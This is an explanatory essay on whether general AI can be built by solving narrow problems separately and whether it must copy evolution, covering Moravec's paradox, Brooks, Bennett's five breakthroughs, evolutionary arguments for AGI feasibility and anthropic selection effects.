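# Can general intelligence be built by solving narrow problems one at a time, and must AI copy evolved designs?

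## The two questions and the terms they need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of mental tasks that people do. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Most researchers have approached the goal indirectly, by treating one ability, such as recognising objects or planning a route, as a separate problem.

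People dispute two questions about this way of working. The assembly question is whether researchers would get general intelligence by solving enough of these problems and putting the solutions together. The copying question is whether engineers must copy what evolution produced. It arises because the only general intelligence anyone has seen came from biological evolution. People often argue about both questions at once and take an answer to one as an answer to the other.

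### The terms, with a household robot as the example

Suppose a company sells a household robot, and its owner asks it to fetch the chess set and play a game. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) noted in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that computers could already beat any human at chess, but nobody had yet built an effective system that could walk to the shelf, take down the set, lay out the pieces and move them during play. The company builds its robot from separate products: a vision program that identifies chess pieces, a gripper controller, a navigation program, a speech recogniser and a chess engine.

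Each of these is a *narrow system*, one that engineers built or trained for a single task or a small family of tasks. Its ability is a *subproblem* when researchers pursue it as a separate target. *General intelligence* is the much wider ability defined above, and it comes in degrees. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* points out that people cannot play chess as well as the best programs, but a person can learn far more kinds of things than the chess computer Deep Blue could.

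*Integration* means making separate abilities work together in one system that acts in an open environment. If the cat knocks over a bishop while the robot's camera points elsewhere, the chess engine keeps calculating from a position that no longer exists, even though no single part has malfunctioned. The public forecasting question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) makes integration a requirement. It requires one unified system and excludes a set of specialised programs cobbled together to pass its tests.

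An *agent* is a system that chooses a series of actions to achieve a goal, as the robot does when it crosses the room, opens the cupboard and carries the box back. An *intention* is a goal that a system settles on and that organises its later actions until it meets the goal or drops it. If the doorbell rings during the game, a robot that intends to finish will answer the door and come back to the board, while a robot without that intention will need a new instruction to resume.

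Definitions of AGI differ on whether they include any of this. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for them using ten abilities taken from the theory behind human intelligence tests. It includes planning among the skills it lists, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that definitions of this family leave out autonomous agency. A system could therefore score well on this list and still lose track of the chess game when the doorbell rings. Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, but theirs include "executive functions" (the abilities behind goal-directed behaviour) and two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which use the others jointly.

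*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. The company could train the gripper this way, with a reward each time a piece lands upright on its square. A *foundation model* is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. One training run can yield translation, summarising and programming together, without anyone having solved each as a subproblem, so a robot with a foundation model at its centre is only partly an assembly of separately solved parts.

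### Four positions

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, answers yes to the assembly question and no to the copying question, picturing AGI as an "archipelago of experts" made up of millions of specialised modules with no unifying principle. The case rests on how narrow human expertise is. Surgeons' skill at one procedure carries over poorly even to closely related ones, and chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. If people count as intelligent on those terms, Kilov argues, so should a big enough collection of specialist programs, and nothing in the proposal requires the modules to resemble parts of a brain. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes a similar society of specialist models, but requires that the specialists cover enough domains and that they be integrated, meaning that the society must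 resolve conflicts among them and pass structured information from one to another.

In *The whole brain architecture approach*, Yamakawa (2021) answers yes to both questions. The plan is to build a computing module, often one that learns, for each organ of the brain, including the neocortex, hippocampus, basal ganglia and amygdala, and to connect the modules as the brain connects the organs. The approach follows the brain because engineers could combine learning mechanisms in far too many ways to search, and the brain is one combination that works. Similarly, *Brain-inspired AI Agent* (2024) assigns the function of the primary visual cortex to an image-recognition network and that of a prefrontal region to a language model.

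One can also reject assembly and still want to copy nature. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) discusses an image classifier that labels a cow on sand as a camel because it gives too much weight to the background. Engineers can correct any one such error, but the paper compares correcting all of them separately to an unwinnable game of whack-a-mole. It proposes training artificial agents through a sequence of tasks that follows the evolution of animals, so that they acquire the same foundations animals have.

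One can also answer no to both questions and train one large model on broad data, so that its abilities develop together. Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls the general idea the generalisation-based approach, in which a system handles new tasks by generalising from earlier experience. He contrasts it with a task-based approach that optimises for each task separately. *Position* (2026), which argues for coordinated teams of agents, calls the belief that scaling a single model is enough a "dogma". Someone who denies that AI must keep borrowing from biology can still accept that it has done so in the past. Zador and colleagues, for example, trace the convolutional networks used in machine vision back to research on the cat's visual cortex.

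Even advocates of copying evolved designs seldom claim that AI *must* do so. Yamakawa grants that machine intelligence need not respect biological constraints, but recommends the brain as a way to narrow the search. For such writers, the open question is how much work copying saves.

### Three things one might copy

The finished *design* is the structure of brains and bodies. People who want to copy it disagree about how much detail to copy. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) reports the view that the brain is needlessly complex, so AI should take inspiration only from high-level functions such as reasoning. It also reports the reply that it is unrealistic to observe and implement those high-level structures directly.

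Researchers could also copy the order in which abilities evolved. Zador and colleagues suggest starting with movement towards food and away from threats, then adding the ability to combine several senses, navigate to remembered places and weigh risks against rewards. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier urged a similar programme.

The *process* is natural selection, in which variants arise and the more successful ones leave more descendants. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposes copying this process because Darwinian evolution is the only method known to have produced general intelligence. The copy would be an algorithm that generates AI by learning network structures and learning rules while producing the training environments. Evolution needed an enormous amount of computation, so the algorithm has to be an abstraction that keeps whatever drove evolution's success.

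*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes an inner algorithm from an outer one, which helps separate design from process. When researchers use RL to make a program play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm turns the pixels on the screen into moves, and the outer algorithm edits the inner one so that it tends to improve. In the history of life, the brain is the inner algorithm and natural selection is the outer one. An engineer who copies the design writes something like the inner algorithm directly, while one who copies the process runs an outer algorithm to find it.

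A single proposal can adopt one of the three without the others. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes its plan as repeating the evolutionary process, but the plan keeps evolution's order and drops selection. It replaces random mutation with gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's settings step by step to reduce its errors, and it lets each generation inherit what the last one learned. The paper supports following an order with a small calculation. Suppose that reaching a good solution takes 20 either-or choices, with no feedback until the end. An exhaustive search has to try up to $2^{20}$ paths, about a million. If four recognisable waypoints divide the route into five stretches of four choices each, every stretch has $2^4 = 16$ paths, and the whole search needs at most $5 \times 16 = 80$ trials. Any reliable intermediate goals would save as much, so the case for evolution's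 order also depends on the claim that animal history is a good place to find them.

Evidence against copying in one sense may not apply to the others. A chess engine that works nothing like a grandmaster's brain is evidence against any need to copy the brain's design, but it is irrelevant to whether a household robot should learn to move about before it learns to reason.

### The argument and the counter-argument

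Those who expect piecemeal work to succeed reason roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence consists of many abilities, which appeared over a very long time and were useful to animals that lacked the later ones.
2. Natural selection produced them without foresight, so no step required a plan of the whole.
3. Engineers do have foresight, and they can solve the same subproblems by means that no animal uses.
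4. Joining the solutions is a further subproblem, or a series of them, open to the same kind of work.

Hence each solved subproblem shortens the road to general intelligence, and nobody has to copy the brain. Their opponents start from the whole:

1. General intelligence belongs to a complete system that perceives, remembers and acts in an open environment, and that forms lasting intentions.
2. Parts that work alone may fail together.
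3. Lasting intentions take shape only in the working whole. Training for them must therefore reward long stretches of action, and it must solve the problem of *credit assignment*: working out which earlier actions caused a later success or failure.
4. Training of that kind may be much harder than training all the parts.

Hence researchers could solve nearly every subproblem on their list and still have most of the work ahead of them.

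Clune gives three reasons why parts may not work when combined. There are very many ways to combine them, a module that works well with some modules may work badly with others, and it is hard to find the fault in a machine with dozens or hundreds of interacting, opaque parts. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) similarly argues that AGI research supplies the "body parts" but that an "integrative blueprint" has to come from elsewhere. The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further and objected to dividing intelligence into such parts at all.

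Solving narrow problems could help in building general intelligence without being enough to produce it. In an online exchange, *David Eagleman* (2012), one participant asked whether the other was certain that none of the subproblems then under study would help in building a general system. The other conceded that nobody can prove that. The concession is small because the counter-argument depends only on the solutions being insufficient.

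### Why forecasters care

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, warns against estimating how far off AGI is by counting solved tasks. Such estimates rely on what Mitchell calls the first-step fallacy, the assumption that any advance on a narrow task is a step along a continuum that ends in general intelligence. Mitchell borrows the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's comparison to a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards landing on the moon.

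Hendrycks and colleagues do something close to counting. They give each of their ten abilities a weight of 10% and add up the results. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%; they treat the remainder as a measure of the gap before AGI. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a sum lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another, and recalculates with a formula that can forbid this:

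$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here the $s_i$ are the scores on the $n$ abilities, and $p$ sets how much strengths can offset weaknesses. At $p = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary average. At $p = 0$, the geometric mean replaces the formula. At both $p = 0$ and $p = -1$, one very low score greatly lowers the result. Fourati puts GPT-5 at 58% for $p = 1$, 16% for $p = 0$ and 0% for $p = -1$. Averaging over this range of $p$ gives 24%.

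Almost all of the difference comes from one ability, the long-term storage of new memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero as well. It is 16% only because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, so the exact figure of 24% deserves little weight. Fourati's calculation for an imagined successor is more telling. Raising memory storage from 0 to 30%, with everything else unchanged, adds three points to the ordinary average but raises the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

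If abilities simply add up, a forecaster can extend the line from 27 to 57 and read off a date. If they depend on one another, the count may overstate progress by climbing for years while the whole system stays badly limited, and then understate it when one repair changes a great deal at once. The forecaster can't use either formula to determine which is true, because both start from abilities scored separately and assume a rule for combining them.

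Several kinds of evidence bear on that rule and on the two arguments. The evolutionary record can show the order in which abilities appeared in animals, but not whether that order was necessary. Reasoning from blind selection can establish that a route by small steps exists, but not how much effort an engineer would need to follow it. Engineering history supplies cases in which copying nature helped or hindered, but it is hard to know which of them resemble intelligence. Theory can prove results about combining parts under stated assumptions. Training experiments test the matter more directly, by checking whether practice on one task improves performance on another (*transfer*) or damages it (*interference*). Measurements of the training required can show whether long chains of action are as hard to learn as assumed in the counter-argument. Systems in use show which gaps persist as breadth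 grows. Surveys and forecasts record what experts expect, and often show which rule for combining abilities they have assumed without saying so.

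## The order in which evolution produced perception, movement and reasoning

Animals could see, swim and hunt for about half a billion years before any could write or do algebra. People who expect to build general intelligence piecemeal take this sequence as evidence that intelligence can grow one ability at a time. The roboticists Brooks and Moravec used it to infer which abilities are hard.

### Brooks's timeline

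In "Intelligence without Representation" (written in 1987, published in 1991), Brooks put about three billion years between the first cells and the first fish, and placed farming, writing and expert knowledge within the last 20,000 years. He inferred that reasoning and language must be "pretty simple" once an organism can move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. Moving and sensing took most of evolutionary history to develop, so Brooks considered them harder and advised robot builders to start with them.

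Palaeontologists would now change several of his dates:

| Event | Brooks's date (years ago) | Current estimate (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.5 billion | 3.5 billion or somewhat more |
| First fish | 550 million | about 520 million |
| Reptiles | 370 million | 320 to 355 million |
| Dinosaurs | 330 million | about 240 million |
| Mammals | 250 million | about 220 million |
| Primates | 120 million | 55 to 65 million, from fossils |
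| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | about 300,000 for *Homo sapiens* |
| Agriculture | 19,000 | about 12,000 |

These corrections don't weaken his inference, and the later date for modern humans makes the last stage even shorter. A bigger problem is that his list omits the first neurons. The neuroscientist Cisek (2019), in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, dates them to 750 to 800 million years ago, when nearly four-fifths of the history of life had passed. Much of that earlier time went into metabolism, membranes and the machinery of cells, none of which a robot builder has to reproduce. Single cells do steer towards food, so some of that time counts as work on sensing and moving, but not all of it.

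A more modest version of the argument counts only the time since the first neuron. The human and chimpanzee lineages split some six or seven million years ago, so whatever is peculiar to human reasoning evolved in less than 1% of the time since neurons appeared.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec reached a similar view by comparing what laboratories had built. In *The Universal Robot* (1991) he reported that Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that played chess at the level of the world's top 100 players, while the robots then available to find and move the pieces were complex and unreliable. Researchers now use the term Moravec's paradox for this mismatch, in which tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

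Hans Moravec used evolution to explain why perception and movement are harder to program than reasoning. Animals have depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become efficient at both. People overlook this skill because everyone has it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People do it badly in absolute terms, but they had nothing to compare themselves with until computers arrived.

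In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence accepts this account of why people find physical tasks easy, but attributes machines' difficulty with them to a shortage of data. People have filled the web with text about mathematics, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan. The company tested its view on everyday jobs proposed by an outside roboticist, such as turning a key and making a peanut butter sandwich. It gave a model already trained on a wide range of robot tasks extra data for each job, under nine hours' worth in most cases. The model succeeded 52% of the time on average, which is still some way from being useful, while a comparison model without the broad robot training never succeeded. If machines struggled only because evolution had far longer to develop these skills, a few hours of data shouldn't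 have helped this much.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec also tried to measure how much more computing power machines needed. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he started with the retina, whose circuits biologists understand fairly well. It detects edges or motion in about a million regions of an image ten times a second, or 10 million detections per second. A robot vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes over 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).

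Moravec then scaled up his retina estimate by weight, which gave about 50,000 MIPS for a gram of rat brain and almost 100 million for the 1,500 grams of a human brain. This step assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per gram as the retina, and Moravec called the step "a risky extrapolation". In his 1991 essay, he started from the same figure for the retina but estimated a total for the brain ten times lower, so the scaling alone can change the answer tenfold.

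### The robot schedule

Moravec proposed retracing animal evolution with machines. Natural intelligence had grown in small steps through "a chain of viable organisms", and he expected artificial intelligence to do the same, with vertebrate history as a guide to which way to go and how far. Each generation of "universal robot" would have the computing power of a more advanced animal. The 1991 essay dates all four generations, while the 2000 essay dates only the first, to about 2010.

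| Generation | Computing power (2000 essay) | What it adds | Dates (1991 essay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 MIPS | Follows programs for almost any simple chore | 2000–2010 |
| Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | Learns from reward and punishment | 2010–2020 |
| Monkey | 5 million MIPS | Rehearses actions in a simulated world | 2020–2030 |
| Human | 100 million MIPS | Reasons abstractly | 2030–2040 |

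The hardware arrived roughly when he expected. In 2000 he thought two or three more decades of growth would close the gap between personal computers and the brain. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, performs nearly 1,000 trillion low-precision operations a second, about ten times his figure for a human brain. That margin is wide, although the chip's operations are not quite equivalent to the instructions he counted.

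The robots did not keep pace. Moravec correctly predicted the small vacuum cleaner that learns its way around a home and returns to its dock, and companies now ship such machines by the tens of millions. But no one has yet built his lizard-stage robot. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) graded six household jobs in February 2026, and none had reached even pilot use. Laundry folding and bedroom tidying had worked in laboratories, while cooking was still in early research.

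In the autumn, the company Sunday put its Memo robot into 20 unfamiliar homes, where it folded 1,860 garments and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time, as 周 (2026) reported in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. That is impressive reliability at one chore. Across a wider range of chores, the humanoid maker Figure's robot had a 56% success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Hart (2026) in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*. The robot did better at making beds (67%) than at tidying toys (40%).

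By 2025 language models could solve problems at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, years before the decade that Moravec had set aside for reasoning, the final stage of his plan. He had partly allowed for this, since he expected conventional AI research to perfect reasoning programs separately while robots progressed through animal-like stages. The human-level machine would come from "melding" the two. Although he modelled the plan on evolution, joining separately developed reasoning programs and robots has no counterpart in animal history.

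### Whether evolution worked on one problem at a time

An engineer defines a problem and then looks for a mechanism that solves it, but Cisek points out that evolution does not identify problems. Each change has to be possible in the animal that already exists and must not disrupt the later stages of its development, so most designs that an engineer would think sensible were never available.

Evolution constantly reuses old parts for new work. Fins became legs when vertebrates moved onto land about 400 million years ago. Brain structures are reused too, and *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* includes this in its method for dating abilities, counting an old neural structure turned to a new purpose as one possible origin of a new ability.

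Much of brain evolution consisted of enlarging a plan that animals already shared. According to Cisek, vertebrates half a billion years ago had almost all the basic parts of a mammal's brain, in much the same arrangement. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet that people associate with thought, evolved from a region that already linked sensing to movement. Its wiring may explain why it could grow so much. In mammals, incoming fibres form columns, and development can duplicate a column without adding much long-distance wiring.

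Cisek's own theory treats behaviour as a control loop that evolution gradually extended outwards. The earliest cells kept their internal chemistry within a safe range. Some then began to move when nutrients ran low, which regulated the same chemistry by changing their surroundings. Early nerve cells both sensed and acted, and some later specialised in sensing, others in moving and others in coordinating the two. Later animals added circuits for approaching and avoiding things, then for foraging over longer distances, and primates greatly expanded the circuits for reaching, grasping and directing the gaze. On this view, recognising an object is a specialised part of choosing an action, so a hungry animal has more use for the category "edible item" than for "apple".

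If Cisek is right, the usual list of subproblems in AI does not match the steps evolution took. He finds many selection mechanisms in the brain, which arose at different times in different circuits, rather than a single decision-making system. Researchers may still do well to study vision or planning separately, but they can't cite evolution as a precedent.

### Bennett's five breakthroughs

The AI entrepreneur Max Bennett has made the most accessible recent attempt to put the sequence in order. In *Five Breakthroughs* (2021) he defines a breakthrough as one new capability that many physical changes made possible together and that animals then applied in many ways. He compares it to the arrival of electricity in the home. Nobody could explain a single light switch by its own usefulness, but switches, cables and circuit boards all make sense once one knows about electricity. *A brief history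 of intelligence* (2023), his book, names the five:

- Steering, in the first animals with matching left and right sides
- Learning by reinforcement, in early vertebrates
- Simulating, in early mammals
- Mentalising, or modelling one's own and others' minds, in early primates
- Language, in early humans

An animal can steer with a very small brain. A nematode worm with 302 neurons goes forward when a food smell strengthens and turns when it weakens. It also weighs one need against another. In experiments that Bennett described on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 181 Max Bennett*, 2023), researchers put a line of copper, which worms avoid, between a worm and its food. Hungrier worms were more likely to cross.

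The second breakthrough shows how a new ability can grow from an old signal. In the early worms, on Bennett's account, dopamine meant roughly that food was near. Vertebrates added a structure, the basal ganglia, that learned to predict dopamine and to cancel whatever it had predicted. What remained was a measure of surprise, which reinforcement learning researchers write as

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

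Here $r_t$ is the reward just received, $V(s)$ is the total reward the animal expects from situation $s$ onwards, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive $\delta_t$ means things went better than expected, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat what it did. The older neurons that sorted good from bad still drove the dopamine, so the worm's system remained part of the fish's.

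Bennett and Moravec agree on the order of abilities but disagree about which animals had them. Moravec attributed reward learning to the mouse and mental rehearsal to the monkey, while Bennett places reward learning in early fish and mental rehearsal in early mammals. Someone building a mouse-level AI before a monkey-level one would therefore include mental rehearsal at the mouse stage if they followed Bennett, but not until the monkey stage if they followed Moravec.

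Bennett offers his scheme as a useful approximation and concedes most of its weaknesses. It follows only the human line, but doesn't imply that other animals lack the abilities on the list, since evolution often produces the same ability more than once. It passes quickly over the hundreds of millions of years between the first vertebrates and the first mammals, when he thinks surprisingly little of importance changed. An earlier scheme, Paul MacLean's "triune brain", became hugely popular before neuroscientists largely discredited it. It stacked a reptilian brain for instinct, an early mammalian one for emotion and a later one for thought. But lizards have structures related to the supposedly mammalian ones, and the three functions don't sort neatly into the three layers.

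Science in Public reports in *Five steps to a world of intelligent life* that Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein also count five major changes, but theirs lead to five different types of brain, each suited to its purpose. On their account, a jellyfish is a success in its own right, not an early stage on the way to humans. Bernstein (2024), reviewing Bennett's book in *Looking for Rosie*, rejects the project for a different reason, arguing that successful AI will no more resemble a brain than an aircraft resembles a bird. That objection applies to copying the brain's mechanisms, so Bennett's order of abilities could still hold.

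### Every ancestor was a complete animal

Evolution added each new ability to an animal that already worked, rather than developing the parts separately and assembling them later. The worm that could only steer was already feeding, fleeing and reproducing, and so was every one of its descendants in the line leading to humans. Each new ability had to work with the rest of the animal from the start.

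The history of animals shows that intelligence can grow by small useful steps, but it offers no example of vision, planning and speech being perfected separately and then joined. The order in which abilities evolved is therefore weaker support for assembling general intelligence that way. The closest case is the much older origin of the mitochondria in our cells, which descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Evolution did combine two separately evolved things then, but both were complete organisms, and biologists know of nothing comparable in the history of brains.

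Evolution also had to make its parts work together, and it did so gradually, by losing every variant that didn't fit. Engineers can do the same if they improve whole systems, as Moravec wanted to. He expected each generation of robots to succeed commercially, and he noted that customers returned machines that got stuck or fell down stairs after a month of flawless work, but forgave those that lasted six months. Brooks also built complete robots and added layers to them, but he called this a "very approximate hand waving model of evolution" (quoted in Jordanous, 2020, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*) and warned that new layers might interfere with old ones.

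The household robot from the previous section started as a set of separate products. An evolutionary version would start as something like the "tortoises" that William Grey Walter built around 1950, which had one light sensor and two amplifiers and could find their way to a lighted charging hutch. Their successors would gain a gripper, then a memory for rooms, and much later the ability to play chess. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) imagined a robot at an intermediate stage. On its way to fetch a cup, it miscounts the doors in a corridor and heads for a stairwell. A cliff-detecting program that has been running all along takes control and backs it away. Moravec wrote that the robot would seem to an onlooker to have taken fright and forgotten its errand.

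The evolutionary record also fits poorly with the counter-argument that lasting intentions come late, out of the finished whole. In animals the whole came first, and a rudimentary kind of persistence came very early. Bennett suggests that dopamine in the first worms lingered after a food smell had faded and kept the animal searching nearby. A few minutes of searching is far short of following a plan for months, but it is an early form of pursuing a goal.

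### From time spent to difficulty

Brooks's inference holds only if abilities that took evolution longer to produce are harder to build. But evolution wasn't trying to produce anything, so time is a poor measure of effort. An ability may have come late because no animal had a use for it earlier, or because conditions on Earth did not yet allow it. Counting generations instead of years would favour Brooks, since apes breed slowly. At 25 years per generation, seven million years is fewer than 300,000 generations, which small animals that breed every year pass through in under 300,000 years. But either count describes only our own lineage, which is a biased sample because it survived and developed language.

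His claim is also limited to animals that already had a primate's brain, for which reasoning was a short step. It doesn't show how hard it is to build reasoning without such a brain, as AI researchers have done. Programs mastered chess, then Go, then fluent language and olympiad mathematics, while robots were still failing to tidy toys. A machine can therefore reason well about many things without first being able to move around a kitchen, so AI does not have to follow the evolutionary order.

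Evolutionary age is also a poor guide to which physical skills are hard for machines. Engineers have found navigation easier to build than skilled handwork, although navigation is far older and so, by Brooks's reasoning, should be harder. Rivière and Denain report that companies already sell robots that navigate streets, warehouses and the seabed, while most handling of objects remains in the laboratory. They explain that a robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off course without harm, but one reaching for a glass cannot. In Beijing in 2026 a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record, yet *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026) notes that no robot can reliably do a whole load of laundry, from basket to ironing. A running track is far more predictable than a heap of shirts. Tolerance for error, predictable surroundings and plentiful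 data all seem to be better guides to what is hard for machines than the date at which an ability evolved.

It is unclear whether language models, which developed in the reverse order, skipped the long first stage or acquired its results indirectly, from text written by people who had learned to see and handle the world. Chess programs more clearly skipped that stage, because they can become superhuman by searching positions and playing against themselves, without any descriptions of the world. But chess is a narrow skill, and no system as broad as a language model has yet learned without using what people have recorded.

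## Whether engineers can reach by design what evolution reached by selection

Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, and many people conclude that engineers, who can plan, ought to manage it too. Moravec argued along these lines from the 1970s. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), put the reasoning into two steps:

1. Human-level intelligence is a product of evolution.
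2. If evolution could bring it about, people are capable of building AI fairly soon.

According to this argument, a machine at least as intelligent as an average person will be built within centuries, unless a disaster prevents it or people decide not to build one.

Chalmers notes that someone could resist the argument by holding that evolution had help from a superior intelligence, relied on some non-mechanical process, followed a history too complicated to reproduce, or needed an enormous amount of luck. He adds "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both steps to make these doubts explicit. Anyone who thinks evolution was extraordinarily lucky should then reject the first step, which had looked like an uncontroversial claim about biology without those words.

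### Two arguments in one

The conclusion does not specify a method, so Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two arguments, only one of which has engineers copying evolution. Both assume that intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, meaning that small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains and that life on most planets would follow this path.

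The next step in the argument from problem difficulty is to infer that engineers won't find the problem extremely difficult either, whatever method they choose. The argument depends mostly on this inference. Shulman and Bostrom point out that optimism about human ingenuity must be based on something other than evolution, and that anyone who is optimistic enough doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

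People have quickly achieved some things that evolution never did, which gives some support to the idea that engineers can match evolution by design. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, mentions fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. Evolution has larger populations and far more time, but people can use theories to decide where to search. Shulman treats evolution's record as an upper bound on how hard a problem can be for us. The bound is loose, since evolution gave every primate skilled hands, and robot makers still can't match them even with foresight and decades of work.

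According to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers could rerun evolution by breeding programs on computers fast enough to repeat its work within a human timescale. This approach doesn't depend on engineers being clever enough to design intelligence themselves, but it needs an enormous amount of computing power.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Suppose that only one life-bearing planet in $10^{1000}$ ever produces human-level intelligence. Everyone who asks how intelligence arose will still live on one of those planets and find that evolution produced it there. They would find the same thing in a universe where intelligence evolves easily, so we can't tell which kind of universe we live in just from the fact that humans evolved.

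Shulman contrasts intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence here is evidence that evolving it isn't very hard. The presence of intelligence isn't evidence in the same way, because any observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet, however hard it was to evolve.

This selection effect could undermine both arguments. If our ancestors needed that much luck, engineers rerunning evolution would have to simulate vast numbers of planets, and engineers using other methods would have no reason to think the problem is tractable.

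How much to discount for the effect depends on a dispute in the philosophy of probability. In one thought experiment, a fair coin toss determines how many people exist. If the coin lands heads, ten people wake in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand people wake in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One of these people knows the setup and learns that her room is among the first ten. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

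The *self-sampling assumption* tells her to reason as if she were a random pick from all the observers of her kind. Heads would put everyone in a low-numbered room, and tails would put only 1% of people there, so

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{\frac12 \times 1}{\frac12 \times 1 + \frac12 \times \frac{1}{100}} = \frac{100}{101}$$

The *self-indication assumption* adds that her existence is evidence for hypotheses with many observers. Before she looks at the door, she should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. The low room number cancels this out, and she ends at even odds.

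The two rules give different results for evolution. Under self-sampling, with evolved civilisations as the relevant group, every civilisation finds intelligence in its past whether evolving it is easy or hard, so our existence is not evidence for either hypothesis. Under self-indication, the odds of easy evolution rise by a factor of $10^{1000}$, because it would produce that many times more planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable as easy evolution, a believer in self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that hard evolution is false.

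The self-indication assumption is hard to trust because it overrides nearly any observation. It also makes a person certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like them, as long as they initially gave that any chance of being true. Those who can't accept these results have to look at the details of the evolutionary record.

### Clever animals outside our own line

If we reason by self-sampling, anything our ancestors needed to become us will appear in our past, however improbable it was. Abilities that evolved in other lineages are better evidence of how likely such abilities are to evolve, because we would exist even without them.

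The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and some use of tools. The line leading to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, perform comparably to great apes on several tests.

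So complex learning, memory and tool use can't be exceedingly hard to evolve from a worm, at least on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom identify several places where luck could still hide:

- An octopus brain may work in a way that nobody could extend to human-level thought, just as a chess program can't be extended to other tasks.
- All these animals inherited neurons from a shared ancestor, and perhaps also some obscure gene that mattered later. Eyes evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.
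- No other animal has covered the last stretch, from crow or elephant to human.

The absence of a second species with human-level intelligence is weaker evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve than it seems, because the first species to develop technology tends to occupy the niche, and humans may have prevented any rival from evolving. Some biologists now suspect that comb jellies evolved neurons separately from other animals, which would make neurons look less like a fluke, but the question remains open.

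Mammals and birds evolved their largest brains after an asteroid killed off the big dinosaurs 66 million years ago, so crows, elephants and humans may also owe their intelligence partly to the same accident. Octopuses are a more independent example of evolved intelligence.

### What the timing suggests

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. Humans appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through that span. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to have appeared much earlier. He concluded that it typically takes either about as long as a planet's lifetime, which would be a coincidence, or far longer. He thought the longer time more likely, which would mean that most planets like ours never produce intelligence.

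That counts against the view that the whole process of evolving intelligence was easy. But luck may have been needed only for the origin of life or of complex cells, and AI developers don't have to repeat either.

The economist Robin Hanson used an analogy with lock-picking to work out how many lucky steps evolution could have taken. Someone has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. In the successful attempts, even a lock that would take a million years on average opens in something like a quarter of an hour. Each hard lock typically takes about the same time, however hard it is, and about that much time is typically left at the end.

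Earth has about a billion years left, so a "hard step", one that would usually take longer than the planet's whole habitable life, should have come about once every billion years. The mathematics is short. The chance of completing $n$ hard steps by time $t$ grows in proportion to $t^n$. Among planets that produce intelligence before their habitable period $T$ runs out, the share that do so by time $t$ is therefore $(t/T)^n$. For Earth and seven hard steps,

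$$\left(\frac{4.5}{5.6}\right)^7 \approx 0.22$$

which is close to the 21% that Hanson calculated. With twenty steps the figure falls to about 1%, and hundreds of steps are practically impossible.

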